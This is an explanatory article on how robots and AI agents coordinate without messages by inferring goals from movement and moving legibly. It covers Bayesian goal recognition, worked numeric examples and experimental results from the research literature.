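# Coordination between two AI agents through movement alone

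## What it means to coordinate through movement alone

Two AI agents coordinate through movement alone when they share a task but cannot send each other messages, and one knows something the other needs. The second agent has to work out the missing knowledge by watching the first one move. Researchers in robotics, control theory and the psychology of joint action have all studied the problem, mostly with machines that work close together in warehouses, on roads or in swarms.

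*Learning from My Partner's Actions* (Losey, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes two robots carrying a heavy table across a room. Each can see an obstacle that its partner cannot. If both steer around only what they see and ignore each other, they pull in different directions and may run the table into something. But suppose the front robot suddenly pushes the table to the right when the rear robot expected to go straight. The rear robot sees no reason for the push, so it can infer that there is probably an obstacle out of its sight, and give way without seeing the obstacle itself.

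The *mover* is the agent whose movement is interpreted, and the *observer* is the agent that interprets it. In some papers, the terms sender, speaker, leader or seeker are used for the mover, and receiver, listener, follower or helper for the observer. *Intent* is whatever the mover privately knows and the observer needs to know. The *trajectory* is the sequence of positions or actions that the observer perceives, though not always by sight. When two robots carry a table, for example, the rear robot may feel the push through the table. Each robot is also mover and observer at once, a complication that Losey and colleagues handle by having the robots alternate between speaker and listener roles.

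### Messages, cues and signals

*Explicit communication* uses a channel, such as a radio link, whose only role in the task is to carry messages between agents. *Implicit communication* travels in actions that also serve the task. *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (Chen and Gunduz, 2025) defines an explicit channel as an input-output system that serves only communication, and an implicit channel as one that has another primary job, such as control, but also carries information through slight, purposeful changes to its inputs. Making these changes typically means the controller does its main job less well than it could.

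Bodily movement can communicate through a separate channel or through the task action itself. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) groups gesture, gaze and facial expression with language, because people make them on a different channel from the one they use to lift or pass an object. The paper focuses on actions that perform a task and inform others at the same time, as when a volleyball player exaggerates a pass so that her teammates can tell whether it is going left or right.

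Movement can also inform unintentionally. If the front robot pushes right only to clear a pillar, the push is a *cue*, a movement that happens to be informative. If it pushes earlier or further than the pillar requires so that its partner will notice, the push is a *signal*. Pezzulo and colleagues treat a signal as a deviation from the best trajectory that still gets the job done, and they expect people to make one only when the gain for the joint task outweighs the extra effort. In their earlier work, when only one partner knew the joint goal, she altered her movements until the other's uncertainty had fallen. This helps to distinguish signals from cues, because a cue would have continued even after the uncertainty fell.

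One can tell whether a machine is signalling by looking at the objective it optimises. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) describes a controller that picks the robot's next movements by weighing several terms, one of which is the partner's estimated uncertainty. The robot is signalling if that term has a weight above zero. If the weight is zero, anything the partner learns from the robot comes from cues. An observer who has only the trajectory cannot check the weight. A Stanford AI Lab post on the table research gives three readings of the same action: the partner is avoiding an obstacle, exaggerating its behaviour to point one out, or tugging to see how its teammate reacts. Each reading puts the obstacle in a different place, and on the third there may be no obstacle.

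### What the mover may need to convey

The simplest thing to convey through movement is a goal. The mover is heading for one of several places, and the observer often knows what those places are. Each step that suits one place better than another narrows the possibilities.

A fact about the surroundings, like the hidden obstacle, is harder to convey through movement. The mover's path reflects the fact only while it affects the route, so a pillar ten metres off a robot's route leaves no trace in its movement. A fact can also take more numbers to describe than a movement does. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, a robot could convey the position of the nearest obstacle in a single two-dimensional action, as long as both robots knew how large the obstacles were. When the size varied too, one action could not fully convey both.

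An agent faces a different difficulty when it needs its partner to do something it cannot do itself. It has stopped making progress, so it cannot express the request by moving towards the goal. In *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues study a maze game in which a stuck player makes detours to show its partner which move it wants.

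Not every case fits these types. In Yang and Mavrogiannis's task, a person and a robot carry an object past an obstacle, and the controller assumes that both know where the obstacle and the destination are. Neither has decided beforehand whether to pass on the left or the right, and they negotiate this with each push.

### Plans made beforehand and marks left behind

Two other kinds of coordination also work without messages. In the first, agents follow a plan that someone fixed in advance. Two delivery robots with orders to keep right in corridors will pass each other safely even if both are blind. Such plans can achieve a lot, but a robot that cannot see its partner cannot respond to anything the partner found out after the plan was made, so the rear carrier would never learn of the pillar.

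Agents can also leave marks in their environment, as ants do when they lay down pheromones. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a survey of 29 publications, classes both marks and signals in actions as implicit communication. The grouping makes some sense because both avoid the overhead of a separate channel and both are ambiguous. In either case, an observer must work out whether its partner acted to inform it or was just doing its task. But an agent that arrives an hour later can still read a mark, whereas a movement informs only an observer who is watching as it happens.

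### Why there may be no message channel

Chen and colleagues list limited bandwidth, latency, noise and the demands of the task as limits on communication. In practice, radio links also drop out, and an adversary can jam them. Sea water and rock absorb most radio signals within a short distance. A small battery-powered machine may not have enough power to keep a transmitter on all the time, and two machines from different makers may not share a message format.

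Movement works better as a substitute in some of these cases than in others. Jamming doesn't affect cameras. Murky water blocks sight as well as radio, and rock blocks both completely, so an observer there needs another sense, such as touch through a shared load. Machines from different makers can see each other, but if they share no message format, they probably haven't agreed on what movements mean either. The observer then has to interpret movements by considering what any sensible agent would do in the mover's place.

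### From movement to belief

That inference usually uses Bayes' rule, which states how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. One multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the rear robot estimates a 20% chance that a pillar is hidden on the left. It expects its partner to swerve right with probability 0.9 if the pillar is there, and with probability 0.1 if it is not, because of a slip or a bump in the floor. The partner swerves. The probability of a pillar and a swerve was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a swerve with no pillar was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of a pillar is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. A second, independent swerve raises the probability to about 95%.

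How much an observer learns from a swerve depends mostly on the second of those two likelihoods. If the partner is a clumsy carrier that swerves half the time for no reason, the first swerve raises the probability only from 20% to 31%. An observer therefore needs a model of how the mover behaves, including when it has nothing to report.

Such a model usually comes from a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for what happens. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Suppose a robot loses one point per time step until it reaches a door. The direct route is three squares long, but its floor is wet and each attempt to advance succeeds only half the time, so the trip takes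 six steps on average. The dry route is five squares long, but attempts there succeed 90% of the time, so the trip takes about 5.6 steps on average and the best policy is to go that way.

An observer who believes that the whole floor is dry would expect the robot to take the direct route, which at 90% takes about 3.3 steps. If the robot goes round instead, the observer can infer that something is wrong with the direct route, and so learns about the wet floor. The observer uses the MDP to predict what a sensible robot would do under each hypothesis, then applies Bayes' rule to the robot's actual movement to work out how likely each hypothesis is.

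A standard MDP has one decision-maker that sees the whole state. Losey and colleagues split the state in two, so that each robot observes only its own half. The resulting model, a decentralised MDP, is far harder to solve because finding the best joint behaviour is NEXP-complete, which means that provably no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. They therefore solve an ordinary MDP for a team that shares all its observations, then have the two separated robots imitate that team's best policy as closely as their view of each other allows.

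### Early work

Research on artificial agents that cooperate in silence began with agents that did not watch each other. In *Cooperation without Communication*, Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1986) asked how rational agents should choose when they cannot exchange messages. They proposed judging the rationality of an agent's whole decision procedure instead of its single actions. Two agents that run the same procedure can each count on the other to reach the same conclusion. The work predates that conference paper, since a December 1984 report, Rosenschein and Genesereth's *Deals Among Rational Agents*, had already generalised it to agents that can communicate and make promises. Formal accounts of how movement carries meaning came much later. Pezzulo and colleagues published theirs, on signalling between people, in 2013, and Knepper, Mavrogiannis and colleagues published one for human-robot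 teams, *Implicit Communication in a Joint Action*, in 2017. Yang and Mavrogiannis, the latter a co-author of the 2017 paper, trace its central idea to conversational implicature, the way a listener works out what a speaker meant but did not state. Any departure from expected behaviour can tell a partner something. A slide based on the 2017 paper, in Knepper's *Informal Specification in Human-Robot Teams*, shows one partner turning a private fact into an action and the other turning the action back into a fact, which then joins their common ground.

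The 2017 account also measures success by *entropy*, which is the observer's uncertainty, in bits, about the mover's goal. Good implicit communication makes entropy small, but entropy need not fall at every step. In the pillar example, the rear robot starts at 0.72 bits, fairly confident that there is no pillar. The first swerve raises entropy to 0.89 bits because it gives the robot good reason to doubt that belief, and the second lowers it to 0.27.

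### How experiments isolate the effect

A team that succeeds without messages may have succeeded because the task was easy. Good experiments therefore run the same task under three conditions: no coordination, movement only, and direct messages. The first shows how well the agents do when they ignore each other, and the third shows how well they do when they can send messages.

Losey and colleagues simulated the table task this way in 1,000 randomly generated rooms per setting. In one version, they added noise to both the messages and the robots' view of each other's actions. At every time step, the movement-only robots swapped speaker and listener roles, and the talking robots sent a message. The table gives the share of trials in which the team reached the goal.

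| Obstacles in the room | No coordination | Movement only | Direct messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7% | 88.4% | 92.5% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 74.7% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 30.5% | 51.2% | 55.3% |

Movement alone closed between 70% and 83% of the gap between ignoring the partner and talking to it. Calculating that share requires the first column, without which the 51.2% result in the most crowded rooms would look like a failure.

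Both ends of the scale depend on the experimenter's choices. The messages in this simulation described only the nearest obstacle, and teams that used them did worse than a team with full knowledge of the room, which reached the goal every time. At the other end, the uncoordinated robots still avoided the obstacles they could see. Chen and colleagues compared their maze teams with a weaker baseline, a helper that moved essentially at random, which makes any gain look larger. But they kept the seeker's implementation the same throughout and changed only the helper's strategy, so the differences can be attributed to the interpreting side. They also counted steps as well as successes, and found that the movement-only teams succeeded almost as often as the message-senders but took longer.

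An experimenter needs a fourth condition to tell whether cues or signals produced the gain. In this condition, the observer interprets the mover's behavior as before, but the mover acts as if nobody were watching.

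## How an agent infers its partner's intent from movement

A planner looks for an efficient way to reach a goal. An observer can work backward from part of a path to the goals that would make that path a sensible choice. Cognitive scientists call this *inverse planning*, and researchers in automated planning call it *goal recognition*. Most methods assume what Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, call keyhole recognition, in which the mover behaves as if nobody were watching. The observer then has only cues to go on, but the same calculation also works when the mover exaggerates its path to help the observer.

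### Turning wasted effort into probability

The observer first lists the places the mover might be going and gives each a prior probability, using equal probabilities if it has no reason to favour any of them. For each goal G, it then calculates how much effort the mover has already wasted if G is its destination. The least effort the whole trip can now take is the effort spent so far plus the least effort needed to get from the mover's current position to G. The observer subtracts from this the least effort needed to get from the start to G. The difference is the wasted effort, which is zero if the mover has headed for G as efficiently as possible.

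The last step turns extra cost into lower probability:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−β [cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to G − cheapest cost from start to G])

P(G) is the prior. The exponential equals 1 when the extra cost is zero and shrinks towards 0 as that cost grows, with each wasted metre cutting a goal's score by the same factor. The rationality parameter β sets the size of that cut. If β is 0, the observer assumes the mover ignores cost, so it learns nothing about the goal from the path. If β is very large, even a slight extra cost rules a goal out. The symbol ∝ means the observer still has to rescale the scores, as with Bayes' rule.

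*Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (Jain, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this expression with path length as the cost. The expression measures how clearly the motion of a robot arm working beside a person shows what the arm is reaching for.

The exponential form comes from two assumptions that Ramírez and Geffner (2010) spell out in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. The first is that a mover's probability of choosing a plan falls exponentially as the plan's cost rises. The second is that the observer can count only the lowest-cost plan that fits what it has seen. Strictly, it should add up the probabilities of all such plans, but there may be far too many. This shortcut can distort the answer. Suppose four routes of equal cost lead to a goal and only one goes through the kitchen. A mover with that goal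 should go through the kitchen about a quarter of the time, but their model gives a probability of a half.

### An example with two goals

Suppose the mover starts at (0,0) and the observer knows that it is going either to (1,4), on the right, or to (−1,4), on the left. Distances are in metres, cost is path length, the priors are equal and β = 5. Each goal is 4.12 metres from the start.

The mover walks one metre straight towards the right-hand goal, leaving 3.12 metres to go. Its extra distance for that goal is 1 + 3.12 − 4.12 = 0. The left-hand goal is now 3.27 metres away, so its extra distance is 1 + 3.27 − 4.12, or about 0.15 metres. The scores are exp(0) = 1 for the right and exp(−5 × 0.15) ≈ 0.47 for the left. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the right-hand goal a probability of 1 / 1.47, or about 0.68.

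With β = 1, the same 15 centimetres count for much less. The left-hand goal scores about 0.86 and the right-hand goal 0.54. The table shows what happens as the mover continues in a straight line.

| Distance walked | Extra cost if going left | P(right), β = 5 | P(right), β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.15 m | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 2 m | 0.42 m | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 3 m | 0.92 m | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 4.12 m (arrival) | 2.00 m | over 0.99 | 0.88 |

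The evidence builds up slowly at first because the paths to the two goals start out close together, although early information is usually the most useful to a partner. The observer with β = 1 is unsure of the goal even when the mover is standing on it, because it treats wasting two metres on the way to somewhere else as quite plausible.

### Goal recognition by planning

Older recognition systems matched observed actions against a library of hand-written plans. Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner that generates plans as needed. Their first version, in 2009, accepted a goal only if the observed actions fitted a perfectly efficient plan for it, so one inefficient step could rule out every candidate goal. The 2010 version ranks the goals by probability instead.

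One demonstration uses an 11 × 11 grid with six possible goals, A to F, and a mover that takes a somewhat wasteful route to E. Up to step 3, the most likely goals are A, B and C. After step 7 they are C and D, and E becomes the single most likely goal only after step 11. The observer reasons correctly, since the early part of the route suited the other goals better.

The method is slow because, for each goal, the planner has to find both the optimal plan that includes the observed actions and the optimal plan that doesn't. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, show that an observer tracking movement on a map can nearly always replace the second plan with the optimal path to the goal, which takes less than half the time. They also prove that the observer can rank the goals correctly using only the mover's starting point and current position.

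This is because the cost so far in the formula above is the same whichever goal the mover has, so it multiplies every score by the same number and cancels out in the rescaling. An observer that loses sight of its partner behind a shelf can therefore resume inferring its goal when the partner reappears, and it can calculate the probabilities for every spot on the map beforehand. But it will form the same belief about a mover that walked straight to a spot as about one that wandered for ten minutes first.

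In *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017), Vered and Kaminka join the path so far to a newly planned path to each goal. They divide the ideal cost by the cost of the joined path and favour goals for which the ratio is close to 1. Masters and Sardina found that the more a mover wanders, the more this kind of formula favours the furthest goal, because four wasted metres are a smaller fraction of a long trip than of a short one. Subtracting one cost from the other instead of dividing avoids this bias.

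### How much of the path an observer needs

In *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled robot on maps from the video game *StarCraft*. The robot took the fastest route to one of seven goals, and a recogniser inferred the goal by comparing the robot's path so far with sample paths prepared for each goal. The researchers compared methods at six moments, from one seventh to six sevenths of the way along. Across all tests, the best version of their method identified the right goal 53.6% of the time, against 14% for random guessing.

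The paper also reports a much higher accuracy of 86.7% for the same version, but the numbers are consistent with a measure that gives credit for every wrong goal correctly ruled out. Random guessing would score about 76% on such a measure. The best version took 20.5 seconds of computing per path because it stretches and compresses time to line up paths travelled at different speeds. A simpler version was right 50.7% of the time and took 0.03 seconds. The simpler version is probably better for a partner that has to act on the answer.

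*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) reports much higher scores on an easier problem, a 9 × 9 grid with a single obstacle. The system learns from recorded journeys how the mover behaves for each goal, then picks the goal whose learned behaviour best matches the new path. The table gives results for one version of the system when the mover takes the shortest route. The score is F1, which combines the share of the system's identifications that are right with the share of true cases it catches. A perfect score is 1.

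| Share of path seen | 2 goals | 4 goals | 6 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Extra goals lower the observer's score most when it has seen very little of the path. By 30% of the path, going from two goals to six lowers the score by only four points.

These percentages don't carry over to other maps, because they depend on where the routes to the goals diverge. If two rooms are at the end of the same corridor, an observer can't tell from the path which one the agent is heading for until the corridor ends, even if that is 90% of the way. *StarCraft* maps have many obstacles, which may be part of the reason for the lower scores there. Goals can be recognized earlier in the Monroe benchmark, where the observer sees a plan's actions instead of a path and most plans differ almost from the start. In *A Probabilistic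 Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), the correct goal was among the new method's top three guesses 65% of the time after 10% of the plan and 90% of the time after 20%. From 30% onwards, both the new method and the older baseline always had the correct goal in their top three.

### When to commit and when to wait

In a shared task, the observer has to decide whether to act on its guess. Suppose that in the two-goal example there is a door at each goal, and a second robot has to open the one the mover needs. If it sets off after the mover's first metre, it saves the team 10 seconds by picking the correct door, but delays the team by 20 seconds if it picks the wrong one. Setting off is better than doing nothing if p × 10 is greater than (1 − p) × 20, where p is the probability of the likelier goal, so p must be above two thirds. At 0.68, the expected gain is only 0.4 seconds.

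But the robot may do even better by waiting. Suppose each further metre of delay reduces the saving by 2 seconds, while a mistake still wastes 20. If the mover keeps going straight, the expected gain is 4.9 seconds after two metres and 5.7 after three, then drops to 3.8 on arrival. So the robot should wait until about the third metre. At the first metre, it can't know that the mover will keep going straight, but waiting is better even if the mover turns. If the mover turned towards the left-hand goal at that point, the robot would be 96% sure of the left by the third metre.

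When the observer sets off depends heavily on β. With β = 1 and the same costs, it wouldn't set off until the mover was about half a metre from the door.

Masters and Sardina also calculate how close a mover must be to a goal to guarantee that it is the likeliest one, whatever route the mover took. In this example, the goals are two metres apart and equally far from the start, so the distance is one metre. A mover less than a metre from one goal is closer to it than to the other. An observer can use this distance to decide where to look, but not when to act, because the two goals can still be equally likely when the mover is exactly one metre from one of them.

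In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built agents that prepare meals together without sending messages, in a small grid kitchen modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. The agents have to work out who is chopping the tomato, who is fetching a plate, and whether a job needs both of them. Each agent keeps a probability for every division of the jobs. It starts by favouring divisions that would get the work done quickly, then updates the probabilities by inverse planning. When a cook's step brings it closer to finishing a job, the agent raises the probability of the divisions that give that cook the job.

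At every step, the agent acts on the most likely division of work and then revises its beliefs. It doesn't wait until it is confident or consider how bad a mistake would be. This is reasonable in a kitchen where a wrong move usually wastes a step or two. It would be a bad rule for the robot with the doors, which would set off within the first few centimetres of movement.

Wang and colleagues compared these agents with several others in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. They also counted "shuffles", actions that undo the agent's previous action, such as stepping right after stepping left. The table gives results for teams of two.

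| Type of agent | Steps to finish | Share of jobs completed | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers partner's job, good starting guesses | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 |
| Same starting guesses, never updates from behaviour | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 |
| Infers partner's job, all divisions equally likely at first | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 |
| Ignores partner, does its own quickest job | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 |

Most of the improvement over agents that ignore their partners comes from good starting guesses about what a sensible team would do. Agents that had these guesses but never learned from their partner's behaviour took only 2.3 more steps than the full version, which also learned from it. Agents that had to work everything out from movement were much slower.

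Watching mattered more in larger teams and harder recipes. With three agents, it saved 6.8 steps. It also mattered when a salad could be put together in three different orders and neither cook could reach everything. Agents that didn't learn would often get stuck, one holding the lettuce and the other the plate, each waiting for the other to put something down. Agents that watched could give way as long as one of the jobs was moving forward. (These agents were all inferring each other's intentions at once, which brings complications of its own.)

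### Where the inference goes wrong

An observer can do every calculation correctly and still be confidently wrong, for example when the real goal is missing from its list. Suppose the mover in the two-goal example is going to a charging point at (4,0), which the observer doesn't know about. After the mover has gone three metres due east, the observer with β = 5 gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.997. Yet going to that goal through this point takes 7.5 metres instead of 4.1, and the goal's score before rescaling is less than one ten-millionth. Neither goal fits the movement, but rescaling hides this because it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

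The observer can protect itself by checking the scores before it rescales them. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a related method by Bobu and colleagues for robots that people correct by hand. The robot gives a correction less weight if none of its current hypotheses explains it well. Most recognition systems have no such check. Elhadad and colleagues call the fixed list of goals a limitation of their system and note that such lists are standard in the field.

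Obstacles that only the mover can see cause a different mistake. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the mover and the observer both know everything about the starting situation, so the observer works out the shortest paths on the same map the mover uses. If there is a wall the observer doesn't know about, a mover heading for the left-hand goal may have to start by going right to get around it. The observer will take this detour as evidence for the right-hand goal.

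The observing agent can allow for possible obstacles by listing combinations of goals and obstacles, much as the robot carrying the table considered a hidden pillar. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance of a wall that would send even a left-bound mover three metres along the right-hand path. After those three metres, its confidence in the right-hand goal is 0.83 instead of 0.99, which better reflects the uncertainty but is less useful. The list also grows quickly. Five goals and ten possible walls, each present or absent, make 5,120 combinations.

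Sometimes the mover has no destination yet and is just exploring. Masters and Sardina tested Ramírez and Geffner's formula on a mover that zigzagged between three goals. With β = 1, the observer was 98% sure of one goal and, about half a dozen steps later, more than 99% sure of another. When the mover headed for a goal and then walked in loops, the observer's confidence in that goal rose from 0.969 to 0.984. The increase comes from how the 2010 formula turns cost into probability. With the plain exponential used here, loops leave the confidence unchanged, which is still undesirable.

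The proposed solution is to lower β as the mover's behaviour becomes more wasteful. At each moment, the observer finds the goal that makes the mover look most efficient. It then divides the lowest possible cost of reaching that goal by the lowest cost given the path so far, and sets β to this ratio raised to a chosen power. In the zigzag test, the 98% and 99% fell to 63% and 60%. In the looping test, confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.34 by the tenth visit to the same spot, barely above the one third that a guess would give.

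The adjustment helps less when the partner's goal is missing from the observer's list. If the observer in the charging-point example multiplied its β by the square of the ratio, β would drop from 5 to about 1.5. The observer would still be 86% sure of the right-hand goal, because lowering β only makes the probabilities of the listed goals more even and can't add a goal to the list.

Sensor noise does the most harm early in a movement. If a camera places the mover 20 centimetres too far to the left after the first metre, the probability of the right-hand goal falls from 0.68 to 0.53. The same error after three metres only lowers it from 0.99 to 0.97. An observer that relies on the latest position is especially vulnerable to a single bad reading. For this reason, *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi, 2023) compares the whole sequence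 of observations with each candidate path and averages the distances, even though one position would be enough with perfect sensors. Other work, such as *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), explicitly excludes noisy observations and assumes that every observed action is accurate.

A wrong β makes the observer too sure or not sure enough of the mover's goal. If a clumsy mover's true β is 1 but the observer assumes 5, then after three metres the observer is 99% sure of the right-hand goal when it should be 71% sure. Assuming too low a β produces the robot that waits until its partner has nearly reached the door.

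β has no universal default because its value depends on the units of cost. For example, 5 per metre is the same as 0.05 per centimetre. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) treats β as a setting to tune to how efficient the mover seems. Ramírez and Geffner's published code uses 1. An observer that has seen its partner finish earlier trips can choose β better by checking how much longer those trips were than necessary.

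Tuning β doesn't help if the mover is efficient but has habits the observer doesn't know about. Elhadad and colleagues placed two goals in opposite corners on the far side of a grid, so that starting due east was equally efficient for both. But their mover always went north first when its goal was the northern one, so an observer that knew this could tell from the first eastward steps that the goal was the southern one. A recogniser that had learned on its own how to reach each goal efficiently couldn't distinguish the goals from those steps, and its F1 score stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5 with 20% to 40% of the path visible. The versions that had learned from the mover's earlier journeys scored 1.

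They found a similar gap when the mover made pointless turns before every action. With six goals and 30% of the path visible, the recogniser that assumed efficient behaviour scored 0.57, and the best recogniser trained on examples scored 0.84. Seven recorded journeys per goal were enough for training in the grid. But the journeys have to come from a mover with the same habits, and an observer meeting a partner for the first time has no such recordings.

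## How an agent moves so that its intent can be read

An observer can infer a goal from whatever path the mover takes. A mover that knows this can simulate the observer's inference for each possible movement and choose one that would bring the observer's belief closer to the truth.

### Predictable and legible movement

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable movement from legible movement, which roboticists had often treated as the same. Movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early. They compare predictable movement to the handwriting in a diary, done with as little effort as possible, and legible movement to the more careful handwriting in a note that someone else has to read.

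If there is only one bottle on a table, a hand that reaches straight for it is both predictable and legible. With two bottles side by side, a straight reach is still predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. Swinging out to the right on the way to the right-hand bottle makes the reach less predictable but more legible.

### Scoring a path

Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, averaged over the whole trajectory, with early moments weighted more:

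legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) · (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the duration of the trip, so the weight T − t is largest at the start and falls to zero on arrival. The probability comes from the observer's inference formula.

In the earlier example, with goals at (1,4) and (−1,4) and β = 5, the right-hand goal has a probability of 0.68 after the mover walks one metre from (0,0) straight towards it. If the mover instead walks its first metre sideways, to (1,0), it is 4 metres from the right-hand goal and 4.47 from the left-hand one. The left-hand goal's score is then exp(−5 × 0.472) ≈ 0.094 times the right-hand goal's, so the right-hand goal's probability is 1 / 1.094, or about 0.91. At constant speed, the sideways start raises the legibility of the whole path from 0.74 to 0.88 but lengthens the path from 4.12 to 5.00 metres.

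A planner can find such paths by making many small improvements. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the most predictable path, stored as a chain of points. It calculates how the score would change if each point shifted slightly, then shifts the points in the direction that raises the score, spreading each shift along the path to keep it smooth. It repeats these steps many times. The path bends away from the wrong goal because the score is higher there, without any explicit instruction to exaggerate.

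How much a bend helps depends on the scene. The closer together the goals are, the further the path has to bend to show which one the mover wants. If three goals are in a row and the mover wants the middle one, the straight path is the most legible, because a bend either way would point to a neighbour. The planner may also take the mover closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, if the wrong goal is on the other side.

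### Why exaggeration has to stop

Without a limit, the planner may never stop bending the path. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that in a two-goal scene like this one, moving the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score. If the mover in the example walked ten metres sideways before turning, the formula would give the right-hand goal a probability above 0.999. A real partner would probably decide that the mover was broken or going somewhere else. The formula doesn't account for these possibilities, or for the unlisted charging point, because it compares the two goals only with each other.

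One way to model a more sensible partner is to add a third possibility, that the mover is doing something else, and give it a fixed score of 0.05 before rescaling. The table compares four ways to cover the first metre before heading straight for the right-hand goal.

| Position after first metre | Whole path | P(right), two goals only | P(right), with "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the straight path | 4.12 m | 0.68 | 0.66 |
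| (0.6, 0.8) | 4.22 m | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 4.41 m | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| (1, 0) | 5.00 m | 0.91 | 0.20 |

For an observer who considers only two goals, the first 10 centimetres of extra path raise the probability assigned to the agent's actual goal by 17 percentage points, and the last 59 centimetres raise it by only one. For an observer who also considers a third possibility, moving a metre sideways is much worse than giving no signal.

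Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to cap the path's cost. The planner looks for the highest legibility score among paths that cost no more than the cap, and if an improvement would take the path over the cap, the planner pulls it back. In the example, a cap of 4.5 metres would allow the path through (0.8, 0.6) and rule out the sideways metre. (They call the cap β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

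An online experiment with 297 people tested where the cap should be. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they thought they knew which goal it was heading for. One group saw the predictable path, and each of the other six saw paths planned under a different cap, doubling from 10 to 320. Scores, which were higher for earlier correct answers, improved up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off.

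The researchers had expected them to fall at high caps. They suspected people were stopping the video before the confusing part, so they showed 90 more people the whole first half of a path and then asked for a guess. People who saw the path with a cap of 320 were less confident than those who saw the path with a cap of 40, and more inclined to believe the dot was going to neither goal.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 432 people, compared predictable and legible reaches by a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Legible reaches scored 6.75 on average and predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was small. For HERB, people didn't even find the straight reach more predictable than the curved one. The researchers asked five other people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One person expected it to come in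 from the right so that its big hand wouldn't knock over the other object. A planner that models its observer's expectations incorrectly may exaggerate a path without making it clearer.

### Newer tests with people

In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people shared control of a robot with a program that guessed their goal. When the robot's movement made the program's guess clear, people could see sooner that it was right and let the robot take over. Their effort fell by 27%, while the average time per task rose from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds. In the researchers' simulation, which used software in place of people, effort had fallen further, by 47%.

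In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that legible movement didn't significantly improve people's judgement of when to correct a robot. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could push the arm if they thought it was about to fail. The arm moved predictably, legibly or illegibly, and was set to succeed in either 25% or 75% of its attempts. With the more competent robot, people first intervened after 13.6 seconds on average when it moved legibly and 13.5 when it moved predictably. The robot's competence made more difference. People let 11% of the less competent robot's failures go uncorrected, but only 3% of the more competent robot's.

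With ten people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of legibility. The task may also have been a poor fit for legible movement. In half of the planned failures, the arm was heading for a spot on the workbench instead of a hole, and exaggeration helps most when the observer knows all the possible goals.

A robot also has to choose which intent to make legible. When it meets someone in a hallway, that person may care less about its destination than about which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compared robots that signalled their destination to people walking past, robots that signalled their passing side, and robots that adapted their signal to the person's reaction. As the title states, the effect of legible motion depended on which intent the robot expressed and on whether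 the person was distracted.

### Separate actions and uncertain results

Many agents choose one action at a time instead of following a smooth path, and can't be sure what each action will do. For such agents, *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) uses a Markov decision process (MDP) with a different reward. In each state, the reward is higher for actions that point more strongly to the true goal rather than to another. An agent that maximises this reward over time behaves legibly. The reward doesn't depend on the steps that led to the current state, so it suits an observer who judges each action separately.

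The test used only software agents. A leader knew the order in which the team had to collect six food items, and a follower had to infer it. Neither could pick up an item alone. The leader acted efficiently in half of the runs and legibly in the other half. The follower inferred the order in both, so comparing them shows what the signals in legible action add to the cues that efficient action already provides.

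There were 250 runs of each kind on each of seven grids. A legible leader helped the follower identify the next item half a step to one step sooner on grids of up to 8 × 8 squares, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on grids from 10 × 10 to 20 × 20. The whole task also took significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. On the other two, the difference was one step: 38 against 39 on the smallest grid and 54 against 55 on the 8 × 8 grid.

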